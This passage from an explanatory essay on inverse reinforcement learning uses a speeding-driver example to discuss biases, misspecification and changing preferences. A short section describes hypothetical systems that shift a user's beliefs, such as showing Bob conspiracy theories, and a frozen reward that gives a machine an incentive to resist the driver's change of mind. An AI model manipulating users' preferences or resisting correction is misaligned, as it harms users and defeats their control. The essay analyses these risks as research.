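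Behaviour is still informative in many cases. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision by the agent in a changed environment. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions further. But if the observer knows that something about certain variables has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

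They also show that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that the outcome would have been equally good had the person affected belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible both with the agent believing its decisions are fair and with it believing they are far from fair.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows an agent's whole policy but not its reward, while Bellot and colleagues consider one who sees the outcomes the agent values but knows only part of its policy. Someone who trains a machine on real recordings usually knows neither the reward nor the whole policy.

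### Are the missing assumptions normative or psychological?

Some assumptions that behaviour cannot settle may be ordinary psychology. Whether the driver misread the speedometer is a question of fact, and we could answer it with an eye tracker and a few questions if we accept that people usually mean what they say. That is also an assumption, but every science depends on assumptions that its data do not prove. Lewis thought that the common-sense theory of persons is partly a definition of desire and partly an empirical claim that nearly all human beings have states that fit the definition. On this view, the missing assumptions are about how human minds work, and the theorems show only that watching behaviour is a poor way to discover them.

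On the opposing view, the principle of charity requires us to interpret people as wanting what they ought to want by our own standards. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that for Davidson, nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without being sensitive to norms of coherence and rationality. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person in three different ways. If so, the desires an engineer infers from the driver's log depend partly on what the engineer thinks is worth wanting.

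Each description seems right for different cases. Almost no one needs to take a moral position to reject the theory that the driver wants to crash. If we grant some modest assumptions about how minds work, the driver's speech, physiology and resemblance to other people all count against it. Lewis concedes in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that the original problem was too individualistic, because facts about others of Karl's kind also matter.

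It is harder to say what a driver really wants if they love the speed while driving and regret it every evening. Even if psychologists could measure the pleasure and the regret exactly and predict when each would occur, their account of the driver's mind could be complete without saying which of the two shows what the driver really wants. Lewis allowed that some people's desires are indeterminate, and suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. An engineer still has to set the cruise control to some speed, even if the driver's desires are indeterminate.

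## Can human biases be modelled and corrected for?

Behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from the errors they make, but psychologists have other evidence about errors. They have documented many *biases*, which are systematic departures from the choices that would best serve a person's own aims. An engineer can include a bias in the behavioural model, use that model to infer the reward, and then build a machine that pursues the reward without the bias.

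Correcting for a bias matters most when it makes someone choose the wrong option more often than the right one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoker's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

### Preferences that reverse with time

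Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds and take the $100. This is called *time inconsistency*. One model that produces it is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how strongly the person favours the present. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person prefers the $110.

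Standard IRL uses a constant discount factor γ. This *exponential discounting* is the only kind that never causes preference reversals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym to illustrate a reversal under hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than staying at home for 0. When the time comes to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

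What people do about this depends on how they deal with their own future choices:

- A *resolute* person buys the membership and exercises, because they stick to the original plan.
- A *naive* person buys the membership but does not foresee the change of mind, and goes home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of mind and does not buy the membership.

All three people have the same rewards and discount them in the same way. Without discounting, the plan is worth 13 to each of them, but an observer who saw two of them skip the gym could easily conclude that they didn't value exercise.

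### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from a few short walks. Their simulated neighbourhood has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, but it passes a doughnut shop and she eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route that avoids this shop and reaches the café. The two may have similar preferences, but Alice may be naive, failing to foresee the temptation, while Beth is sophisticated and plans around it.

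But there are other explanations. Alice may have wanted a doughnut all along and not known that the nearer branch was open. Beth may have been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed.

The program considers many possible people. Each has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a discount strength k, and a noise parameter that works like β. A restaurant gives one value on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at first but disappointing overall. The program then applies Bayes' rule:

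P(person | walks) ∝ P(walks | person) × P(person).

Under the prior, P(person), all values within fixed ranges are equally likely. If Alice knows which shops are open, the program infers that she is either naive or choosing almost at random. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and had previously gone to the café. They rated several explanations for each route, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

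In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without any background information. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program's three best-scoring explanations for each route were the same as theirs.

In the final experiment, 50 people saw one walker make three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The full model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants chose the café.

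This shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but the evidence for the café is weak. The participants' figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. The 59 per cent also depends on the prior, and rises if the prior makes very noisy choice less likely. More importantly, agreement with human judges shows only that the program interprets people as other people do, because the walker was imaginary and had no actual preference to check. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

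### The driver with and without a bias

Suppose each fast trip gives the driver an immediate benefit of 1 and costs them an average of 3 in fines and higher insurance five weeks later. If the driver discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 and delays in weeks, the cost feels like 3/6 = 0.5 when they choose how fast to drive. Speeding therefore feels 0.5 better than keeping to the limit. With β = 1.69, the odds of speeding are exp(1.69 × 0.5) = 2.33, so the driver speeds on 70 per cent of trips.

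An engineer who assumes the same β but no discounting infers that speeding is worth 0.5 more to the driver than keeping to the limit. An engineer who knows how the driver discounts and that the immediate benefit is 1 can infer that the later loss is 3. Without discounting, speeding is then worth 1 − 3 = −2. Given the same log, a driving assistant should therefore always speed under the first model and never under the second. The table gives the assistant's regret per trip.

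| True value of speeding | Always speeds | Never speeds | Speeds on 70 per cent of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |

If the true value is −2, an assistant that ignores the bias does worse than one that copies the driver. Because that mistake is so serious, an engineer should choose the assistant that never speeds unless they are more than 80 per cent sure that the value is +0.5.

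Even if the engineer knows exactly how the driver discounts, the log alone is not enough to calculate the corrected value of −2. It shows only that the benefit minus one sixth of the cost is 0.5. A benefit of 1 and a cost of 3 would fit, but so would a benefit of 0.5 and no cost, which would leave the corrected value at +0.5.

Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments where every task eventually ends, even unlimited observations of someone who discounts hyperbolically leave the reward too ambiguous to determine the best policy under exponential discounting. Correcting for the bias requires this switch from hyperbolic to exponential discounting. The theorem assumes that any reward function is possible, so outside information that rules some out, such as the size of the fines, can still help.

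Choices made in advance can help too. Suppose the driver must decide four weeks before a trip whether to fit a speed limiter. The benefit of speeding then feels like 1/5 and the drawback like 3/10, so keeping to the limit feels better by 0.1. The driver would choose to speed 46 per cent of the time, while a driver who did not discount would still choose to speed 70 per cent.

### The cost of the wrong model

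*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much it matters to model a bias correctly. The researchers simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. Each simulated person planned with a standard formula altered in one way. For example, some looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their control over chance, and some expected good luck.

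The main tests used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each reward function. The researchers scored the observer by *log loss*, the negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour, because misinterpreted evidence can make an observer confident in the wrong answer. For example, with two equally likely reward functions, an observer that learns nothing has a log loss of 0.69. If misleading evidence lowers the probability it assigns to the true reward function to 1 per cent, its loss rises to 4.6.

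When the observer knew the bias, however, biased people could be more informative than perfectly rational ones. Every kind of bias had this effect at some strength, except one based on *prospect theory*, in which people are less sensitive to differences between large gains or losses and can weigh losses more heavily than gains.

A bias can make a reward function easier to infer, as in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the log loss for inferring which of four reward functions it had was 1.383, almost the same as for guessing. When it planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever its reward, while the short-sighted driver overtook by going off the road if speed mattered enough and otherwise merged, so its choice gave some information about its priorities.

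An observer that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. But to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, an observer needs a precise model of the bias. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, though they have not tested this on people.

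### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that a complete account of how people's wants lead to their actions would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Every practical behavioural model is therefore wrong somewhere. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They ask whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

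| Assumed model | Best policies are right if | Full ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | The model has no errors | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person's most frequent actions are the best ones | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | The errors are of certain kinds that are hard to describe simply | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

So if the driver's 30 slow trips are errors, the Boltzmann model still identifies the best policy, whatever caused the errors. But if the 70 fast trips are the errors, as they are for the driver who underweights later costs, the model identifies the wrong policy.

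None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about the effects of actions. This worries Skalse and Abate because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. However, they use tests that require exact agreement, and they expect a nearly correct discount rate to give similar policies.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of human behaviour doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. If actions are continuous, like steering angles, then for any dataset and any assumed model there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by making their behaviour differ from the model's predictions only at the exact actions in the dataset,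 which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

They also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model.

The model's error measures how far its action probabilities are from the person's, given the true reward. The constant c comes from assuming *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

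Researchers tested the idea with ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The players often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. As the researchers brought their model of the players closer to the players' actual behaviour, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. But the only part of the reward that had to be inferred was the position of the pad, which the researchers already knew.

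The unbiased model is badly wrong about the driver who discounts the later consequences of speeding, so this is not an example of a small error with a large effect. An unbiased driver for whom speeding was worth −2 would speed on about 3 per cent of trips, while this driver speeds on 70 per cent. But an engineer would need to know the true reward to discover the error. The result gives a reason to improve behavioural models, but not a way to check one from the log.

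### Options the person did not consider

A model can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shopper never notices the cheaper pack beside it, which has more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

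Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through grids containing lava, and robots with incorrect lists of the routes available to those people. They compared each robot with one that had the correct list. The median loss was zero, but the average loss depended on the kind of error. When the robot's list included all the person's options plus a better one that wasn't available, the average loss was 0.228. When the list included a better, unavailable option but left out some of the real ones, the average loss was 2.059.

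In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. For example, a person might have only two routes, both bad, and take the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's model of the available routes leaves out the other bad route and includes shorter routes with less lava, the robot will infer that the person wants a long walk through lava.

A robot's mistakes about which options a person had can also cancel out. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then zero, because the harm from one mistake equals the benefit from the other.

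The driver may never have thought of leaving ten minutes earlier. An engineer who assumes the driver considered and rejected this may infer that they love speed, when they only wanted to arrive on time.

### Learning the biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as ignoring biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

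Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan, using a neural network as the planner. Behaviour alone is not enough to infer both a person's planning and their rewards, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the person is close to optimal. In the first version, they trained the network on 7,000 simulated demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. In the second, they first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

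They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, most of them biased. A machine that used the inferred rewards obtained 89.5 per cent of the best possible reward with the first version and 86.4 per cent with the second. Training the same kind of network to assume Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7 per cent, and assuming optimal choice gave 67.0 per cent. When the researchers left out the initial training on optimal planning, the second version obtained only 2.6 per cent. Without that training, it still predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids better than any other method, so predicting actions well did not mean that it had found the right rewards.

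The network planned only approximately, which reduced its performance. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner achieved 98.1 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though their full results are more mixed. The exact planner also did better with every biased demonstrator that chose without random noise, but it did so badly with some of the noisy ones that its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9 per cent.

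In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) assign a probability to each whole policy and update these probabilities as they watch someone act, so a repeated error becomes evidence of a habit. Under ordinary Boltzmann rationality, each error is independent, so a driver who has misjudged a bend nine times is no more likely to misjudge it on the tenth. Their method predicted people's behaviour as well as models trained by imitation, with far less data. However, it does not determine whether a habit is a mistake.

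A more recent model allows a person's foresight to vary from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to records of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The researchers trained several policies on one shared reward function, with each policy counting the reward over a different number of future steps. A separate program then learned how to mix these policies in each situation.

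The new model correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of actions for pedestrians and 71.8 per cent for drivers, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Behavioural cloning did better than both, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. The inferred foresight was loosely related to participants' scores for anxiety and impulsiveness, though the link with anxiety was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for performance in the game.

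The inferred reward changed much less than the predictions. Its correlation with the reward from the standard method was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. A better model of how people plan can therefore predict their actions more accurately without greatly changing the estimate of what they want.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

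Hyperbolic discounting is a bias only if caring less about later consequences is an error rather than part of what the person wants. Behavioural economists have to make the same distinction between errors and preferences when they recommend policies. They usually remove the effects of error from people's choices and treat what is left as their true preferences, an approach that Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call *preference purification* in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016).

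Some errors are easy to agree on because nobody thinks the person wanted the outcome. In a 2004 article on addiction, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule for harder cases. An analyst decides which choices are relevant to a person's welfare. Option A counts as better than option B if, in those choices, the person never chooses B when A is also available. The analyst can exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for example because of a failure of attention or memory. A driver's fast trips would be excluded if the driver had misread the speedometer.

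The rule is less decisive for the driver who discounts later consequences. Leaving random variation aside, this driver prefers to speed when at the wheel but to keep to the limit when deciding four weeks ahead. If both choices are relevant, neither option counts as better. If only one is relevant, the option preferred in that choice counts as better. The driver understands the options both times, so neither choice can be excluded for a failure of attention or memory.

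Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that people always have true preferences to recover. They argue that preference purification relies on a model of a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that this model has little support in psychology. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Joe may have no false beliefs and make no mistakes in reasoning. His desires may simply depend on the display, and perfect intelligence and self-control would not necessarily give him a fixed preference.

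Requiring the driver to be consistent over time would not settle the matter either, because exponential discounting is consistent whatever the discount rate. At a rate of 20 per cent a week, the later cost of 3 is worth 0.98 at the time of the trip, so speeding is slightly better. At 10 per cent, it is worth 1.77, so keeping to the limit is better. The value of −2 came from assuming that the driver should not discount at all.

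The critique is weaker when the error is a false belief. A driver who misreads the speedometer has a definite aim, and we can correct the misreading without deciding what the driver should want. People can also show which of their own choices they regard as errors, as Beth does when she takes the long way round and as the driver would by fitting a speed limiter. Fitting the limiter would be a good reason to build an assistant that keeps to the limit, but the engineer would still have to decide that the driver's plans count for more than the driver's choices at the wheel.

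## What if the demonstrator's preferences change or are still forming?

Suppose the dates in the log show that the driver exceeded the speed limit on the first 70 trips and kept to it on the last 30. At least four different histories could lie behind this record:

- The driver was learning how to get what they want. They always wanted a cheap trip, but took 70 trips to realise how much extra fuel speeding uses.
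- The driver was finding out what they want. They expected to enjoy fast driving and eventually noticed that it made them tense.
- The driver's wants changed. They enjoyed speeding until they had a child, and then no longer wanted to take the risk.
- The driver's choices depend on context. They now take a child to school along this road, and would still speed if they were alone.

If the driver slowed down after learning about fuel, or about their own tastes, they would now call the early, fast trips mistakes. If their preferences changed, they can say that the fast trips were right at the time. If they slowed down because a child was in the back seat, the early trips still show what they want when alone, so a machine needs to know who is in the car.

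A policy cloned from the whole log speeds on 70 per cent of trips in every case. A policy cloned from the last 30 trips never speeds, which suits all of these drivers except the parent travelling alone. Asking the driver may help, but it is hard to tell whether a preference is new or the driver has only just discovered it. Someone who says "I never really liked speeding" may have recognised a long-standing dislike or may be misremembering what they used to like.

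### Learning from someone who is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person learn, for example a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The person sees the reward for each action they take, while the observer sees only the actions. The true reward never changes, so learning how to get something and finding out what one likes are mathematically the same problem in this model.

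Their weaker assumption is that the person is a *no-regret learner*. If R\*(a) is the true reward for action a, the person's total regret after T choices is

T × max R\*(a) − (R\*(a₁) + … + R\*(a_T)) ≤ f(T),

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. The person may make any number of mistakes, as long as their average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn the best action with a very simple rule:

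1. Before each trip, guess that the driver's previous action is the best one.
2. Acting on this guess earns exactly what the driver earned on the previous trip.
3. With rewards between 0 and 1, the guesses therefore lose at most f(T) in total, plus at most 1 for the first guess, which has no previous trip to go on.

Suppose keeping to the limit is worth 1 and speeding 0, and the driver never speeds after the first 70 trips. The guesses lose at most 71 in total, or 0.0071 per trip over 10,000 trips. A similar rule works for several situations if the observer remembers the person's last action in each.

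But the observer cannot learn how much better the best action is. A driver who has never exceeded the limit has no regret if keeping to the limit is worth 1 and speeding 0, or if both are worth 0.5. The log is the same in both cases, so the observer must make the same estimates. Under at least one of the two reward functions, those estimates will be wrong about some action by an average of 0.25 or more, however long the observer watches. An assistant deciding whether to speed to a hospital would need to know how much better it is to keep to the limit.

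The other assumption is that the person gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. They choose by the Boltzmann formula, but with their current estimates of the rewards, which approach the truth. The observer can then approximate the reward itself:

1. Count how often the person has taken each action. As the person learns, the early, badly informed choices become a smaller share of the total.
2. The frequencies therefore approach those of a fully informed Boltzmann-rational person.
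3. Take the logarithm of each frequency and divide by β, which turns the frequencies into differences in reward.

Suppose a driver speeds on 70 of the first 100 trips and on 30 per cent of trips after that. With β = 1, speeding is really worse by 0.847. After 100 trips, the observer infers that speeding is better by 0.847. After 1,000 trips, the overall rate of speeding is 34 per cent, and the observer infers that speeding is worse by 0.663. After 10,000 trips, the estimate is that speeding is worse by 0.828.

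This works because a Boltzmann-rational person keeps making informative mistakes, whereas a no-regret learner may stop. As with any Boltzmann model, the observer has to know β and fix a constant that cannot be inferred from the person's choices. The observer also needs far more data to learn about actions the person rarely takes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm can also predict the choice probabilities of a fully informed Boltzmann-rational person, with a total error that grows only with the square root of T. The conjecture covers both a single repeated choice and tasks with many situations. They have not found such an algorithm, but they prove that, for a single repeated choice, it would also limit the loss from acting on the predicted best action.

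Averaging over the whole record works badly if the person's preferences change. A driver who sped on 70 per cent of 10,000 trips, had a child, and then sped on 30 per cent of the next 1,000 would have an overall rate of 66 per cent, so the method would still infer a preference for speeding. A policy frozen after the first 100 trips would keep a beginner's mistakes after the driver had stopped making them.

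### Preferences that form when someone asks

Both results assume that the person has a definite reward to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already have. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research. What people say they prefer can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. It can also depend on how the options are worded. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the probabilities were identical.

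Suppose a rental company offers a driver a car with a speed limiter for $30 a day or the same car without one for $35. The driver takes the cheaper car, which suggests that going without the limiter is worth less than $5 a day to them. But when asked to name a price for going without it, they say $8. An engineer who used only one kind of question would get a consistent answer and miss the conflict. A policy trained on those answers and then frozen would keep treating an effect of the question format as a lasting preference.

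This evidence does not show that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Most drivers, for example, know they don't want to crash before anyone asks them. Kanwal and Tran also report that choosing an option can make people value it more afterwards, but most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

### Systems that change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual model of states and actions by giving the person a changeable outlook θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each outlook has its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The designer has to choose which outlook's reward the system should maximise.

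In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it −100. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores it +100. Suppose that showing him nothing always scores 0 and that the system runs for five days.

| Whose scores the system adds up | Conspiracy theories every day | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day, as he is that day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
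| Those Bob would give with his initial outlook | −500 | 0 |
| Those Bob would give with his final outlook | +500 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's scores at the time converts him, because four days of enthusiasm outweigh one day of dislike. If it ran for only one day, it would not convert him. A system that maximises his final scores would convert him even if it ran for only one day, because by the end of that day he approves of what it did.

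Maximising the initial scores protects Bob here, but it can also trap him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, it will keep supplying the theories and will try to win him back if he loses interest. This objective can also lead the system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though, once he is a poet, he scores every step of that life at −10.

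We can't tell from the numbers alone which objective is right. A nervous driver could have the same scores as Bob, with an assistant that suggests taking the motorway in place of the conspiracy theories. The driver finds the first motorway trip unpleasant but enjoys later ones. In this case, many people would want the assistant to make the suggestion. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics as their own example can make the influence look desirable.

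Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either encourages influence that the person might reasonably object to or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious permits a policy only if every outlook the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. The examples are small and constructed, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

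A frozen clone does not plan ahead to maximise a reward, so it has no incentive to change people. It can still change them, because it copies whatever influence its demonstrators had. A clone of a persuasive salesperson, for example, will also persuade customers. A frozen reward function is riskier, because a machine that plans to maximise what the driver wanted at the time of recording has an incentive to resist the driver's later change of mind.

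### Whose preferences should count?

Philosophers asked this question about people's own decisions before engineers asked it about machines. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) describes the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves, giving equal weight to every part of their future. On that view, hyperbolic discounting is a mistake.

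In the second part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that this theory is unstable because it treats the difference between people as supremely important but the difference between times as unimportant. If I may ignore your desires because they are not mine, perhaps I may also ignore my future desires because they are not mine now. That reasoning leads to the present-aim theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what they want at the time. If instead I must be impartial between times, it is unclear why I should not also have to be impartial between people, as morality often requires.

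According to the present-aim theory, a policy trained on past demonstrations and then fixed is no longer justified as soon as the driver's aims change. The self-interest theory instead requires the policy to serve the driver's interests over their whole future, which a log of past trips may predict badly.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self should rely on its own beliefs about the world but take a weighted average of all the selves' values:

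U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the value that self i gives to an outcome and the weights α add up to 1. A self gets more weight if it has more in common with the present self, such as memories, beliefs and values, or if it made sacrifices from which the present self benefits. The formula requires a common scale for the values of different selves, and some philosophers doubt that one exists.

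Suppose the driver used to value speeding 2 units more than keeping to the limit, but now values it 1 unit less and always will. If the past self has weight w and the present and future selves share the remaining 1 − w, the weighted average is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1, so speeding comes out ahead only if w is more than a third. A policy cloned from the log, which has 70 fast trips followed by 30 slow ones, in effect gives the past self a weight of 70 per cent because that self made more trips. Pettigrew's reasons for giving a self more weight do not include the number of recorded trips.

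Pettigrew's rule can favour an option because it changes someone's tastes. In one of his examples, a cafeteria offers two menus. The first is a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, followed by the sorbet. The second is a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream only slightly less, followed by the ice cream. He thinks you should obviously take the first. By the same reasoning, giving the later Bob enough weight would justify converting him. In work on *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's warning that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values, so Bob's later gratitude is weak evidence that the system treated him well.

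L. A. Paul's work raises a difficulty for anyone trying to predict what they will value in the future. According to *Transformative Experience* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as what durian, a strong-smelling fruit, tastes like and whether they enjoy it. Others, such as becoming a parent, also change what a person cares about most. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether someone who foresees such a change should decide based only on their preferences beforehand.

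If Paul is right, even a complete record of the driver's life before parenthood may not show what the driver will value afterwards. Records from other parents could help an engineer forecast how a typical new parent drives, but they would not show whether this driver should defer to the values they might hold as a parent. If the policy was fixed before the birth, the engineer would at least need to review it afterwards.

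### Two proposals from 2026

Kanwal and Tran argue that any system people use often will affect how their preferences develop, so developers should govern that effect. They propose five constraints. A system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper values, and people should be able to endorse the result when they look back. It should not change preferences too much or too fast, or make people's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

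Kanwal and Tran express the limit on influence as a budget. At each step, a designer measures how much the preferences expected with the system differ from those expected under a baseline, and these differences must total no more than a fixed amount B. For teaching software, the baseline might be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of difference and the size of B for others to choose, and acknowledge that such choices involve normative commitments. They also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline if a person's preferences are already developing under addiction or discrimination.

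In their view, imitation and IRL favour the early preferences that people reveal in demonstrations. A frozen driving policy would therefore need checks on how it affects the driver over the years, as well as on how well it drives. They would require fewer checks for a system whose influence is slight and brief, so a robot that stacks boxes could probably stay frozen.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) treat preferences as products of social life. In their theory, people mostly act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this, much as a language model continues a text. They cite as evidence a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows. The makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in their designs, and many explained a design choice by saying it was the Hadza way.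 An IRL algorithm that assumed optimal choice could wrongly infer from such a custom a preference about how the bow performs.

Leibo and colleagues argue that IRL cannot handle someone who likes rock music and later prefers electronic music, because it assumes a fixed reward. Standard IRL methods do assume this, but an engineer can let the reward depend on the date. The engineer then has to decide how quickly the reward may change. If a driver's reward can change on every trip, it can be made to fit any sequence of actions, and none of them will count as a mistake.

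If this theory is right, a frozen policy preserves the norms of a particular time and place. Suppose drivers exceed the limit on this road because everyone there does. When the norm changes, recordings from hundreds of drivers will go out of date together, so adding more old recordings will not help. Newer recordings would update the policy but not necessarily improve it, because norms, as Leibo and colleagues stress, need not be fair or efficient.

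## Do comparisons and ratings need weaker assumptions than demonstrations?

A passenger who cannot drive can often tell a smooth trip from a frightening one, and so can say which of two trips was better without demonstrating good driving. People can recognise many good results that they could not produce, so preference learning needs competent judges rather than competent performers. This is a weaker requirement when the result is easy to inspect, like a full cup of espresso, but it is not obviously weaker for a long medical answer, which can take as much knowledge to check as to write.

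### From comparisons to a policy

The standard formula for comparisons is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which T-REX also uses for ranked demonstrations. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is

exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))).

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. If a passenger prefers a slow trip to a fast one in 70 of 100 comparisons, the fitted reward is 0.847 higher for the slow trip, just as it was 0.847 higher for speeding in the driver's log.

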